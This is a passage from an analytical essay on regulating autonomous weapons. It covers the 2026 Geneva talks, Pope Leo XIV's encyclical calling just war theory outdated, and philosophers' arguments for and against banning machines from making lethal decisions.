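A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that countries wanting rules had softened their positions because they feared leaving with nothing. That fear gave Russia an advantage, since a state content with no agreement can wait while others make concessions. A realist would expect the state that loses least if talks fail to get most of what it wants, as Russia did in Geneva.

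Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, called it "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years". Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, said the delay would put civilians at risk because armies were already using the technology.

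### Why the objectors objected

Russia argued that existing international humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. It also cited its own 2024 working paper, in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate prohibitions. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol.

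The American delegation had explained more of its reasoning in 2025, when states argued over whether to require human control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, it wanted a shared reading of existing law and warned against "a subjective approach that varies in its implementation depending on the state". Austria replied that human control was close to existing legal concepts, since the law already links control over an attack to being able to predict its effects. It added that states had introduced new concepts for new technologies before.

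The American worry is reasonable, because a vague rule would bind careful states more tightly than careless ones. But voluntary guidelines would vary even more between states, so the worry is a better argument for a precise treaty than for no treaty.

Russia's argument that existing law is enough also fits poorly with how it negotiated. A protocol that merely codified that law would add little to Russia's obligations, but Russia objected to the word "negotiate" even after the text had been cut back to an instrument that might not bind anyone. Russia may have feared that codifying the law would settle disputes about its meaning in ways it would dislike. The explanation could also be bureaucratic, since the head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions allowing negotiations of any kind.

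### Whose moral language?

Delegates argued mostly in terms of the laws of war. Supporters of a treaty said these laws were not designed for automated targeting, opponents said they were sufficient, and the ICRC asked for "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The convention encourages this framing because it exists to restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Both criteria apply to conduct in war, not to whether the war should be taking place.

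Some governments have used broader moral language elsewhere. At UN consultations in New York in May 2025, Austria (2025) said that humanity was "passing a defining threshold" with the development and use of these weapons. This statement goes beyond legal compliance, but it doesn't condemn war.

None of the states quoted from the conference made a pacifist argument. Panama, which has no army, co-sponsored a proposal for a protocol that would regulate how other countries fight. Before the talks began, Pope Leo, who has called just war theory outdated, supported the ICRC's request for binding rules. A government that rejected all war would gain little by saying so in Geneva, where it would be trying to persuade countries with armies.

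Openly realist statements are rare too, though Russia has come close. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that at a UN debate in May 2023 a Russian diplomat acknowledged that many delegations gave priority to human control, then said, "For the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different". Russia's wish to balance humanitarian concerns with defence interests is weaker evidence of realism, because the laws of war are also meant to balance humanity against military necessity.

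As Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans said that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" over military AI (Newswav, *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*). Realists use the same model. If Brekelmans is right, rivals share an interest in an agreement they can check, so governments have reason to work on verification rather than abandon the talks.

We can infer little about what governments believe from the scarcity of pacifist and realist arguments. Legal language is the easiest way to address 127 other states, so even a state that cares only about its own advantage has good reason to use it. Russia's conduct on the last night matches what a realist would predict, whatever its diplomats said about the law.

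### A treaty without the major powers

Supporters of a ban could leave the convention and write a treaty among themselves, as states did for mines. Amnesty International UK called for this in 2021, after an earlier round of talks failed. Løvold now thinks that states serious about protecting people will have to look elsewhere. Supporters could also go through the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. Ninety-eight states would be more than enough to open negotiations there.

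The philosopher Maciej Zając, who opposes a general ban, doubts that such support means much. In *Beyond Deadlock* (2022), he examined a list of about forty states that had endorsed a ban. He considers China's endorsement almost certainly insincere. The other states either do not expect a regular war within two decades, and so would give up little, or expect to face a technologically superior enemy and would like that enemy to give up its advantage.

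If realists are right, a treaty of this kind would not change what the United States or Russia builds, though it could still influence them a little by making the weapons disreputable. The United States hardly used anti-personnel mines for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, though it never joined the treaty banning them. But it sent them to Ukraine in 2024, when it judged that they would help against a Russian advance.

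Zając thinks regional bans are more promising. Thirteen of Latin America's twenty states were on the list, including all the region's major military powers. The precedent is the Treaty of Pelindaba, which keeps nuclear weapons out of Africa and had 43 ratifications by August 2022. Neighbours who mainly fear each other could avoid an arms race this way, without waiting for the United States or Russia. A realist can accept such a ban, since each member would gain security from the others' restraint.

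A regional ban would not protect its members from an outside power, as Zając acknowledges. Zając also suggests that the Treaty of Pelindaba succeeded partly because the nuclear powers wanted Africa to stay free of nuclear weapons, and they applied diplomatic pressure and watched for violations. But governments whose companies export drones have less reason to help a regional ban succeed, because those companies would lose customers.

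### Rules on use

States could instead restrict the most dangerous uses and leave the rest alone. Zając would start with limits that cost armies little:

- a ban on giving autonomous weapons nuclear warheads or conventional ones of similar power;
- a moratorium on automating the work of senior officers and their staffs;
- a moratorium on attacking people, which would leave the weapons free to attack tanks, warships, aircraft and targets that commanders have explicitly marked;
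- a moratorium on very small autonomous weapons, which terrorists could smuggle;
- a moratorium on software that changes its own behaviour during combat;
- a ban on non-state groups making, owning or trading the weapons.

Zając prefers moratoria that states would renew every few years, because nobody knows whether engineers will eventually make autonomous weapons comply with the laws of war. Zając also argues that campaigners act immorally if they delay these measures in the hope of a full ban, since an unregulated arms race would do far more damage than restricted use against military equipment. The governments that wanted a treaty in Geneva accepted one compromise after another in a single night and still could not get a commitment to negotiate, so this criticism does not apply to them. It applies somewhat better to Stop Killer Robots, which Løvold reports had urged states before the conference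 to reject any mandate for less than a protocol.

A realist would expect the nuclear rule to succeed, because it protects every government from a catastrophe and takes away nothing that most of them want. The rule on targeting people is less certain to succeed. Zając argued in 2022 that most of the military advantage lies in attacking equipment. But small drones have since become one of the main causes of infantry deaths in Ukraine, and an army that relies on them may want them to keep working when jamming cuts the radio link. The rule against learning in combat is hard to enforce, as Zając concedes, because violations would be difficult to detect.

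States can also make looser pledges. Arms Control Association (2026) describes UN discussions on military AI in which participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary promise to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They reached no consensus. A realist would expect states to keep a voluntary promise only while it suited them, and to be most likely to break it in a long war.

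### No first use

Zając also proposes a no-first-use policy as a fallback in case autonomous weapons never become able to follow the laws of war. A state could own the weapons but would promise not to use them unless an enemy uses them first. The 1925 Geneva Protocol worked much like this for the powers that reserved the right to retaliate with gas.

A no-first-use pledge requires the least trust of the options left after the Geneva talks. A state that destroys its weapons under a ban is vulnerable if its rival cheats, but a state that promises only not to use them first can still retaliate with them. The pledge may therefore appeal to the governments that blocked a treaty.

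The promise not to use the weapons first deters states only if retaliation comes quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a war will last another 24 months. Using the weapons first gives the attacker an advantage of 5 points a month until the enemy uses them too. After that, the attacker is 1 point a month worse off than if neither side had used them. If the enemy takes four months to respond, the attacker gains 20 points and then loses 20 over the rest of the war, so breaking the promise benefits the attacker only if the response takes longer. Each side must therefore keep weapons ready, so the policy would not stop states from building them.

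It also depends on knowing who used the weapons first, which is harder than it was with gas. Gas leaves symptoms and chemical traces, but a drone's wreckage may not show whether a person or a program chose the target. A government could accuse its enemy of using the weapons first as a pretext, or mistake a malfunction for a deliberate breach. Campaigners say that armies have already tested or used such weapons in Ukraine and Gaza, so states would have to agree on a starting date. They would also have to agree on exemptions for systems such as the automatic guns on warships.

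A realist would expect a no-first-use rule to hold between rivals that can both retaliate, and to fail where only one side has the weapons. It would not protect demonstrators whose government used the weapons against them, because they could not retaliate.

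## What did the pope conclude about AI weapons after calling just war theory outdated?

In Geneva, governments argued about what the laws of war require and seldom mentioned just war theory, the moral theory behind them. Six months earlier, the Catholic Church, the institution most closely associated with that theory, had published a long document on AI. In it, Pope Leo XIV calls the theory outdated and then judges AI weapons in the same chapter, which suggests that they can be judged without it.

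Leo signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026 and presented it at the Vatican ten days later. It is an encyclical, one of the most authoritative forms of papal teaching, and he addressed it to everyone, not only Catholics. The change of tone was sudden. In April the American bishops' chairman on doctrine, James Massa, had explained the pope's remarks on war by citing the just war theory that the Church had taught "for over a thousand years" (USCCB's *U.S. Bishops’ Chairman on Doctrine Issues Clarification on Just War Theory*).

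### The sentence about just war

Leo mentions just war once, in paragraph 192, where he writes that the theory "has all too often been used to justify any kind of war" and "is now outdated". He adds that this is "without prejudice to the right to self-defense in the strictest sense", so a country under attack may still fight. In *The Pope’s Historic Encyclical*, the political scientist Maryann Cusimano Love (2026) gives Ukraine's defence against Russia as an example.

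Leo says he is reaffirming this view. The moral theologian Tobias Winright (2026), in *Did Pope Leo actually reject just war theory?*, traces it to Pope Francis, who wrote in *Fratelli Tutti* (2020) that it is "very difficult nowadays to invoke" the criteria of earlier centuries. Francis added in a footnote that the Church no longer upholds Augustine's concept of a just war, a stronger claim that Leo put in his main text.

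The pope gives three reasons for calling just war theory outdated. One is that it has been misused. Another, he told journalists in June, is that it comes from a time when people could not imagine today's weapons. He also writes that humanity now has better ways to resolve conflicts, "such as dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness".

The argument that modern weapons make just war theory outdated is weak, because the theory already takes their destructive power into account. The Catechism, the Church's official summary of its doctrine, requires that a war not cause evils graver than the one it removes, and says that the power of modern weapons "weighs very heavily" in that judgement. More destructive weapons make this condition harder to meet, but they don't make it obsolete. The argument also applies better to nuclear weapons than to AI targeting, which supporters recommend for its precision.

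Love's examples of the better tools are the rebuilding of Europe after the Second World War, the American civil rights movement and the campaign against apartheid. But Europe was rebuilt after armies had defeated Germany, and none of these examples shows how a government should respond to an invasion. Leo seems to concede this by making an exception for self-defence. His case against the theory is therefore mainly that it has been misused.

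### What Leo says about AI weapons

In paragraph 197 Leo objects that autonomous weapons make war "more 'feasible'" and "less subject to human control", which he thinks undermines the principle that force is a last resort in legitimate self-defence. In paragraph 198 he writes that AI can only make conflict faster and more impersonal, and that it makes violence easier to resort to, turns defence into "threat prediction" and reduces victims to data. He forbids people "to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems" and concludes, "No algorithm can make war morally acceptable."

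Much of this is the threshold argument that Ord examined, and it lacks evidence here too. Leo also overstates it by claiming that AI can only make things worse, since an automatic gun that shoots down a missile may prevent deaths that would have led to a wider war.

The ban on entrusting lethal decisions to machines doesn't depend on those predictions and would apply even to a machine that never hit the wrong person. Leo bases the encyclical on the dignity of human beings, who he believes were created in God's image. People who don't share that belief would need another reason to accept the ban.

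In paragraph 199 Leo says that a general appeal to ethics is not enough and sets out concrete criteria. Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Vatican department for human development, explained them in Sofia on 17 November, while delegates were meeting in Geneva. InfoVaticana's *Czerny, al presentar «Magnifica humanitas» en Bulgaria* (2026) reports three:

- Responsibility: it must be possible to identify and check everyone in the chain, from the people who design and train a system to those who authorise and use it.
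- Time for judgement: whoever decides to use lethal force needs time to weigh the decision, and speed or efficiency must not dictate an irreversible one.
- Protection of civilians: attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, and must also protect the infrastructure that civilians need to survive.

Paragraph 200 contains three requirements that Love calls non-negotiable. People must remain accountable and not let blame be "collapsed into 'the machine'". The use of force must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". Countries must agree on a shared international framework to curb the AI arms race.

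The criterion of time for judgement matters most for AI targeting systems. A ban on autonomous weapons would not have affected Lavender, because an officer formally approved each target. Abraham's source B. spent 20 seconds on each name, which would fail Leo's test, though Leo doesn't say how much time would be enough.

The same criterion is harder to apply to the automatic guns on warships. A crew may have only seconds to stop a missile, so the officer has to make the judgement earlier, when switching the gun on. Read literally, Leo's phrase "otherwise irreversible" could cover destroying a missile, but he probably didn't mean to stop sailors from defending themselves this way.

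A ban or something weaker could meet Leo's demand for an international framework, though he supported the ICRC's call for binding rules before the Geneva talks. He also wants more than a weapons treaty. He considers regulation alone insufficient and writes in paragraph 110 that AI must be "disarmed", meaning freed from commercial and military competition for dominance.

### Did he reject the theory or only its misuse?

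When a pacifist friend asked whether the pope had made all Catholics pacifists, Winright said no. Some journalists had reported that the pope had repudiated just war theory, but the Catechism describes its conditions for legitimate defence as the traditional elements of just war doctrine, so Winright thinks anyone who keeps the right to self-defence keeps those conditions too.

Following the philosopher Gregory Reichberg, Winright also points out that Leo uses just war principles to judge AI. According to Catholic Moral Theology's *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?*, the philosopher Edward Feser has made the same observation. The table compares Leo's main judgements with the usual lists of these principles.

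| Leo's judgement | Paragraph | Matching just war principle |
|---|---|---|
| Force is a last resort, for legitimate self-defence | 197 | Last resort and just cause |
| Attackers must not confuse combatants with non-combatants | 199 | Discrimination |
| The response to aggression must be proportionate | 203 | Proportionality |
| Machines must not make lethal decisions | 198 | None |
| People must be identifiable and accountable | 199, 200 | None, though Sparrow thinks the other principles presuppose it |
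| Whoever decides must have time to judge | 199 | None, though nobody can weigh proportionality without it |
| States must agree on a framework to curb the arms race | 200 | None |

Leo's limits on when to fight and whom to attack come from just war theory. Most of his rules specific to AI do not, but some of them are of little use without those limits. An officer who has an hour to consider a target still needs a standard for deciding whether that person may be killed, and Leo's standard is the distinction between combatants and non-combatants. He doesn't explain why a combatant may be killed, a question on which Walzer and McMahan disagree.

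These limits could also come from international law. David Scheffer, a lawyer and former US ambassador for war crimes issues, thinks the encyclical closely echoes established legal principles (Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope’s Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times*).

Leo does leave out the part of the older theory that allowed wars of punishment. Augustine described a just war as one that "avenges wrongs", and Thomas Aquinas required that the people attacked deserve it because of some fault. A right to self-defence in the strictest sense does not allow such wars. Love adds that Leo rejects "preventive" attacks. This matters less for Walzer's version of the theory, which is mostly about resisting aggression.

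It is less clear whether Leo would allow one country to rescue people in another. Winright recalls that in 2000 John Paul II called it legitimate and even obligatory to disarm an aggressor who threatens a civilian population, if politics and non-violent defence have failed. Francis said in 2014 that it was permissible to "stop" an unjust aggressor, but would not say "bomb" or "make war". Defending strangers isn't literally self-defence, so a strict reading of paragraph 192 might rule out an intervention that Walzer would permit.

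Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, who heads the Vatican's doctrine office, thinks the problem goes beyond misuse of the theory. At a meeting of cardinals in late June, he said that the "very notion" of legitimate self-defence needed a clearer definition, and that the notion of just war "must be revised and refined" (The Dialog). Winright's reading therefore understates the change. But refining the notion of just war would also keep it. The National Catholic Reporter reported that the cardinals discussed replacing "just war" with "proportional defense", which includes proportionality, one of the theory's own principles. Czerny prefers "just defence".

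Leo rejects the theory's name and its wider permissions but keeps most of its conditions. In *Just war in the age of AI* (The Tablet, 2026), Winright and four co-authors make the related point that calling the theory outdated does not settle when self-defence permits armed force. A government under attack still has to ask whether it could stop the aggressor without fighting, whether it could win, and how many people would die.

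This puts Leo a little short of contingent pacifism. Love reports that popes since the Second World War have held, as contingent pacifists do, that almost no conflict meets the criteria for a just war. But many contingent pacifists would reject even a defensive war if it killed too many innocent people for each life it saved, and Leo sets no such threshold.

### Does the theory license war?

Others complained before Leo that just war theory helps governments start wars. Laurie Calhoun, a research fellow at the Independent Institute, an American think tank, makes this argument without appealing to religion. She argues that academics have clung to a framework centuries older than machine guns, aircraft and nuclear weapons, which has left them badly equipped to think about modern war and has given belligerent leaders "broader rationales for war making". She blames habitual deference to the theory's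 early authors and the influence of Walzer's book.

A theory of limits could have this effect because each condition requires judgement, and the government that judges is also the one that wants to fight. It can nearly always describe its cause as defensive and claim that war is the last resort because the latest talks failed. Once it has decided that every condition is met, it can present a war it finds useful as a just one.

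Defenders of just war theory reply that misuse doesn't discredit a principle. Winright quotes the Jesuit theologian John Courtney Murray, who said after the Second World War that the Ten Commandments do not lose their force because people violate them. In *Just War Theory in a Changing World Order*, a lecture published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, the lawyer Charles Stimson (2026) calls the theory "a restraint on power" and compares its misuse to counterfeit money, which is no reason to abolish money. Cardinal Robert McElroy of Washington also said that the theory "was meant to be a constraint on war" (USCCB's *Cardinals describe candid discussions on war, synodality at Pope Leo's consistory*).

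Murray's comparison with the commandment against killing isn't quite right. The commandment only forbids, so a murderer can't cite it as permission, but just war theory permits some wars, and a leader can cite that permission. Stimson's comparison with counterfeit money is better because counterfeiters exploit the value of real money, much as leaders exploit people's respect for justice. Stimson also accepts part of Leo's complaint, since he says officials betray the doctrine when they use it to justify a policy they have already chosen.

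None of these writers counts the wars that just war theory has prevented or excused. The theory seems to have neither prevented nor excused the 2026 war against Iran. Winright says he read more than a hundred articles and interviews that used its criteria to attack or defend that war. But President Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made no pretence of following the criteria, and Vice President Vance mentioned the theory without applying its principles.

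Another problem for Leo's argument is that it relies heavily on misuse, and leaders misuse self-defence too. Fernández criticised Russia and the United States by name for invoking it. He said that leaders who want preventive wars appeal to "unproven preparatory actions for external aggression", and pointed to Gaza, Lebanon and Ukraine (Catholic Culture's *DDF prefect condemns just-war justifications for preventive wars*). If misuse made just war theory outdated, it should have made self-defence outdated as well. Leo responds by defining self-defence strictly, but Stimson could respond by defining just war theory strictly.

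Strictness about self-defence matters for AI because software that predicts attacks can supply the evidence for striking first. In an invented example, a rival is about to attack in one week out of every thousand, and a warning system detects 95 per cent of real preparations but gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of the other weeks. In a thousand weeks, or about nineteen years, it would give about ten false alarms and, on average, slightly less than one true one. More than nine in ten alarms would be false, and a government that struck first each time would start about ten unprovoked wars. Leo's complaint about turning defence into threat prediction therefore makes sense, whatever one thinks of the rest of his argument.

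The Catholic journalist Phil Lawler, in *No, the just-war tradition is not 'outdated'*, draws the opposite lesson from new technology. He thinks a large enough cyberattack might be a just cause for war, and he wants moralists to reconsider pre-emptive war, since a country that hesitates might now be destroyed. He wants to "update, not jettison" the tradition, but his update might permit more wars, while the one Fernández wants would permit fewer. Keeping just war theory therefore settles little until its defenders say whether they would loosen or tighten it.

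### "False realism" and the case for military AI

Leo also attacks what he calls "false realism", which, as Love explains it, is the belief that conflict is inevitable and that states must therefore arm themselves. Leo denies that peace is utopian.

This criticism applies to governments in Jervis's stag hunt, where both can end up building a weapon because each believes the other is bound to build it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a more hopeful view of the rival wouldn't help, and Leo would need to change what the states gain or lose. His proposed framework could do this if states agreed to penalties. The criticism doesn't apply to Morgenthau or Niebuhr, who wanted leaders to weigh the consequences of war and would have agreed with Leo that it is "much easier to start a war than to stop it".

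Craig Albert, who teaches security studies at Augusta University in the United States, doubts that just war theory is outdated. In *A Catholic Security Scholar’s Case for Responsible Military AI* (2026), he says that as a Catholic he feels bound to receive the encyclical with reverence, but he calls his own outlook realist. He argues that democracies must be prepared to use AI responsibly in war to protect the same human dignity that Leo wants to defend, so he recommends that they continue to develop military AI with much stronger safeguards.

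Albert reads Leo as saying that war itself is morally unacceptable, which leaves out the exception for self-defence. With that exception included, the two are closer than Albert suggests, because Leo forbids handing lethal decisions to machines, which many military uses of AI don't do. They disagree mainly about the AI arms race. Albert wants democracies to keep developing these systems because they have dangerous rivals, and Leo regards that reasoning as part of what he wants to disarm.

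Stimson, who defends the theory that Leo calls outdated, proposes rules very similar to Leo's. He lists five commitments:

1. Humans decide whether to use force.
2. Humans approve lethal targeting decisions.
3. Developers test systems under realistic conditions and make them explainable enough for people to review.
4. Commanders can intervene in an attack or call it off.
5. Records, audits and legal review keep people accountable.

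Stimson also agrees with Leo that autonomous weapons may make war more feasible, and he warns officials against using a machine as "a veil for moral abdication". His reasons come partly from just war theory. He argues that proportionality becomes a formula instead of a judgement if targeting outpaces human review, and that distinction suffers if a system can't explain why it marked something as a military objective.

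The main difference is that Stimson's list includes no international agreement. He relies on American policy, citing the Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not require a person to approve each target, so his second commitment is stricter than the policy he praises. Leo's framework would also bind any rivals that joined it.

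### The argument inside the Vatican

Church leaders still disagree about what should replace the theory, or whether anything should. Love says that some Catholic peace groups, including Pax Christi USA, want the Church to abandon it completely, as it abandoned its support for the death penalty. She expects Leo to restore Augustine's emphasis on peace instead. She says the just war tradition was already a minority position in the Church, and that the majority favours a "just peace" approach focused on preventing and ending conflicts. In September, McElroy welcomed the shift towards peace-building and nonviolence, in *With Pope Leo leading, peace teaching is eclipsing just war tradition*.

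Archbishop Paul Gallagher, the Vatican's foreign minister, is more cautious. On 27 October he told foreign correspondents that he was not a pacifist, and he warned against a "dangerous pacifism" that would abandon just war doctrine altogether (InfoVaticana's *Gallagher defiende la doctrina de la guerra justa* (2026)). He wants the Church to reformulate the doctrine for the present, with Catholic soldiers in mind. Three weeks later Czerny told an audience in Sofia that the pope considers the theory outdated, and that people often use the term loosely to justify aggression.

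Soldiers have the most at stake in this disagreement. The encyclical forbids a Catholic officer in an invaded country to leave the decision to kill to a machine. But if her government sends her to defend an invaded neighbour, it is unclear whether she may fight, because this may not count as "self-defence in the strictest sense". Just war theory at least has a list of questions she could use to decide.

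## What else could a ban rest on?

Leo's rule that machines must not make lethal decisions matches none of the usual just war principles, but he defends it with the belief that God created people in his image. Governments of many faiths and none would need reasons that more people can share. Lawyers and philosophers have looked for such reasons in human rights, the history of mass killing, military necessity and public revulsion.

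### A right to human judgment

The philosopher Peter Asaro, who helped to found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in 2009, bases his case for a ban on the human right to life. He thinks people have this right whatever the law says, in peace as well as in war. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody may kill a person arbitrarily.
2. A killing is arbitrary unless someone has considered whether the rules permit it and whether they fit the case at hand.
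3. Only a human being can do that.
4. So nobody may leave a decision to kill to a machine.

Asaro defends the claim about human beings by comparing killing with a trial. A defendant has a right to challenge the evidence and to argue that a rule should not apply in his circumstances. He would lose this right if software judged him, even if it reached the right verdict more often than judges do, because software has no understanding he could appeal to.

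Asaro thinks soldiers need the same kind of judgment. Under the ICRC's guidance on civilians who join the fighting, soldiers judge whether an act is likely to do enough harm, whether it would cause that harm directly, and whether its purpose is to help one side against the other. A man digging beside a road at night might be planting a bomb or mending a water pipe, and no list of features is enough to tell which.

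Asaro also wants whoever makes the decision to have training, good information and time to think, and to be accountable for the result. The officers who approved Lavender's names in 20 seconds each would not meet this standard. If software becomes better than people at telling fighters from civilians, he would want soldiers to use it for advice.

But armies do not give their enemies due process. A soldier may lawfully shoot a sleeping enemy, who has no chance to question anything. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that the right to life still applies in war but that the laws of war determine which killings are arbitrary. If so, a machine that followed those laws would not kill arbitrarily.

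In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus (2022) raises a similar difficulty about dignity. An artillery crew fires at a position without knowing which soldiers, if any, will die there. He concludes that either all such killing threatens human dignity, which would strengthen the case for pacifism, or none of it does.

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) reply in *Programmed to Obey* that the laws of war permit soldiers to attack legitimate targets but do not oblige them to. George Orwell recalled that in the Spanish Civil War he did not shoot an enemy who ran past holding up his trousers, because the man was so plainly a fellow creature. Shany and Shereshevsky think this freedom to hold back is part of human dignity, and they object that autonomous weapons would use force to the full extent the law allows. On this view, the enemy loses the chance that somebody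 will spare him. Soldiers do have that chance in war, although they have no right to a hearing.

Shany and Shereshevsky draw most of their legal support from human rights law. Lawyers usually give the laws of war priority over it in combat because those rules are more specific, but states wrote them before anyone had to consider whether a machine may kill.

The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller replies in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that mercy has a drawback, because soldiers who can feel compassion also feel anger and fear. In an invented example, human soldiers meet 1,000 enemy fighters and 1,000 civilians. They spare 20 of the fighters and wrongly kill 30 of the civilians. Machines in the same situations spare no fighters and kill 10 civilians, so they kill 20 more fighters and 20 fewer civilians. Walzer would prefer the machines, because the fighters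 have lost their right not to be attacked and the civilians have not. A pacifist who thinks most soldiers are innocent would see no improvement, and a revisionist's judgment would depend on which side the fighters were on.

Engineers could also build restraint into a weapon. Wood imagines one that attacks only soldiers who are armed and upright. It would spare some people whom the law allows soldiers to kill. Shany and Shereshevsky could say that nobody chose to spare those particular people, but the weapon would still not kill them.

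Asaro's principle protects tank crews as well as soldiers on foot, so it would prohibit most autonomous weapons, though he leaves room for exceptions such as missile defence. This is a much broader ban than the ICRC proposes. The objection about due process weakens his case in war but not in policing. Police may normally kill only to stop an immediate threat to life, and someone has to judge in each case whether there is one. Christof Heyns (2017), a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, warned against treating "death by algorithm" only as a disarmament matter, because some of the same problems arise in law enforcement.

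Like Asaro, McMahan applies peacetime standards to war. But someone defending himself doesn't owe his attacker a hearing, and a revisionist would insist on human judgment only where it reduced mistakes about liability. Pacifists can support Asaro's rule because it would prevent some killings and, applied to policing, would protect peaceful protesters. They would still deny that careful thought makes the remaining killings in war acceptable. A realist has no reason to accept the argument from rights, although a government may lose allies by ignoring human rights.

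### Killing by system

Defenders of autonomous weapons often point to soldiers who kill out of rage or fear. Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, reply that in some of the worst killings in history, officials sorted people into categories and organised their deaths with little passion. They object to "intensified systematization", in which calculation, classification and efficiency govern the killing. They accept that armies need systems and fixed rules, and they do not compare autonomous weapons to genocide.

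They argue that this degrades the people it targets, because sorting people into categories hides the differences between them. British forces in the Boer War organised drives like a sporting shoot and counted a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded. In Vietnam, American commanders wanted high body counts, and soldiers came to see anyone in a conical hat as a potential enemy. An AI system goes further, since it identifies people by their statistical resemblance to its training data, and they cannot know or correct what the data imply about them.

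Systematic killing also weakens the people who do it. Renic and Schwarz take three processes from the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who studied how people lose their inhibitions against violence:

- **Authorization.** People kill more readily when an authority approves. Operators may treat software as such an authority because it seems neutral and they don't fully understand it.
- **Routinization.** When an organisation divides killing into small technical tasks, few people ever have to ask whether the whole thing is right.
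- **Dehumanization.** Killers stop seeing their victims as people, and also stop seeing themselves as people who make choices.

Renic and Schwarz find all three in the American drone programme. An intelligence source said analysts stopped using the names of the people they hunted and called each one a "selector". President Obama said the machinery became too easy to use, and that he had to impose reforms to remind officials that "this isn't target practice".

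Obama's remark also suggests that governments can correct the problem. So does the fall in civilians' share of the dead in Pakistan, although greater precision did not necessarily mean that officials were choosing targets more strictly.

In *On the new demise of ethics*, Schwarz also criticises just war theory. She argues that its more abstract versions have become algorithmic, treating people as variables in puzzles about how many may die to save how many. Yet she and Renic rely on the theory when they object that autonomous weapons cannot recognise everything that makes a person liable to attack. A pacifist could drop that objection and keep the rest of their case, because anyone who wants less killing has reason to care whether these weapons weaken restraint.

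Heller objects that critics like these compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls his emotions and does what he intends. Real soldiers are tired, frightened and biased, and psychologists have had little success training people out of these biases. Renic and Schwarz themselves cite a finding that misidentification caused nearly half the civilian casualties American forces inflicted in Afghanistan.

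Heller also denies that the laws of war usually require deep understanding. They mostly rely on what soldiers can see, such as a uniform or raised hands, and he calls this their "machine logic". He accepts that some cases need human judgment, such as that of two boys playing with toy guns.

Schwarz and Renic answered Heller in the same journal, the *Harvard National Security Journal*, saying that their case does not require human beings to be good. They accuse him of comparing real soldiers with ideal machines. Some of his evidence for accurate machine vision came from company marketing, including a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in places like shopping malls. They prefer to look at how armies use the technology now. In the American Maven system, people sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds.

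Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, concedes that nobody should trust such marketing. He says his claim that machines will come to obey the law better than soldiers is a prediction that evidence could refute, and that he will happily join the campaign against them if they never do. He expects machines to surpass soldiers in this respect first in the air and at sea, and perhaps never in close fighting in cities. For each type of combat, he would require the state that wants to use a weapon to show that it performs at least as well as soldiers. He asks whether his critics would change their minds if a weapon met that standard.

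Heller's question is fair, but it covers only part of the disagreement. He compares how often soldiers and machines break the law in the same situation. Renic and Schwarz also worry that autonomous weapons change the situation, by making attacks easier to order and widening the category of people who can be attacked. A weapon could make fewer mistakes than a soldier and still have this effect. Researchers could test for it by comparing an army's targeting standards before and after it adopts such weapons. The history that Renic and Schwarz describe is suggestive, but in their examples people did the killing, with rifles, aircraft and drones.

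For the same reason, their argument supports a ban less strongly than it supports rules that apply beyond autonomous weapons. Armies could drop quotas, limit how many targets one officer approves in an hour, and require someone to explain why each person is on the target list. If such rules proved impossible to keep, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would also follow. The argument gives no reason to oppose a weapon that targets radar stations, since treating a radar station as an object degrades nobody.

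Pacifists can accept nearly all of this, though they may ask why only the most systematic killing should trouble anyone. Revisionists share the worry about categories, because for them liability depends on what each person has done, but they would not think it worse to kill a guilty aggressor calmly than angrily. Vietnam, a war that Morgenthau publicly opposed, also gives realists a reason to distrust a system that rewards large numbers of targets.

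### Only the killing that victory requires

Dill and Shue also reject the idea that war can treat people as individuals, but they conclude that Walzer and McMahan both claim too much when they link the rules of war to individual rights. They argue that no ordinary fault in deciding to enlist makes it fitting for a soldier to bleed to death from a grenade or come home paralysed. Many soldiers are also mistaken or unsure about whether their war is just, and no court could settle the question in time.

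Dill and Shue want the rules to limit killing as far as possible without making it impossible for anyone to win. They would permit an act of war only if it is militarily necessary and international law does not otherwise forbid it. Generals have used the word "necessary" to excuse almost anything, so much depends on its definition. Dill and Shue take theirs from the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small explosive projectiles. According to its preamble, the only legitimate aim in war is "to weaken the military forces of the enemy".

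The definition rules out bombing civilians to break their morale, even if that would end the war sooner. Dill and Shue also object to seeking a quicker victory by killing political leaders who have no military role. Soldiers may attack enemy soldiers because that is how one army defeats another. The rule implies nothing about whether the dead deserved it, and leaving these killings unprohibited isn't approval of them. They are unprohibited because armies would ignore a law that stopped them from fighting effectively.

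Dill and Shue do not discuss autonomous weapons, but their proposal would make such weapons easier to justify than Asaro's would. Instead of judging anyone's responsibility, a machine would only have to recognise members of the enemy's forces, which Heller thinks machines may come to do well. Fighters without uniforms would remain a problem, as they were for Lavender.

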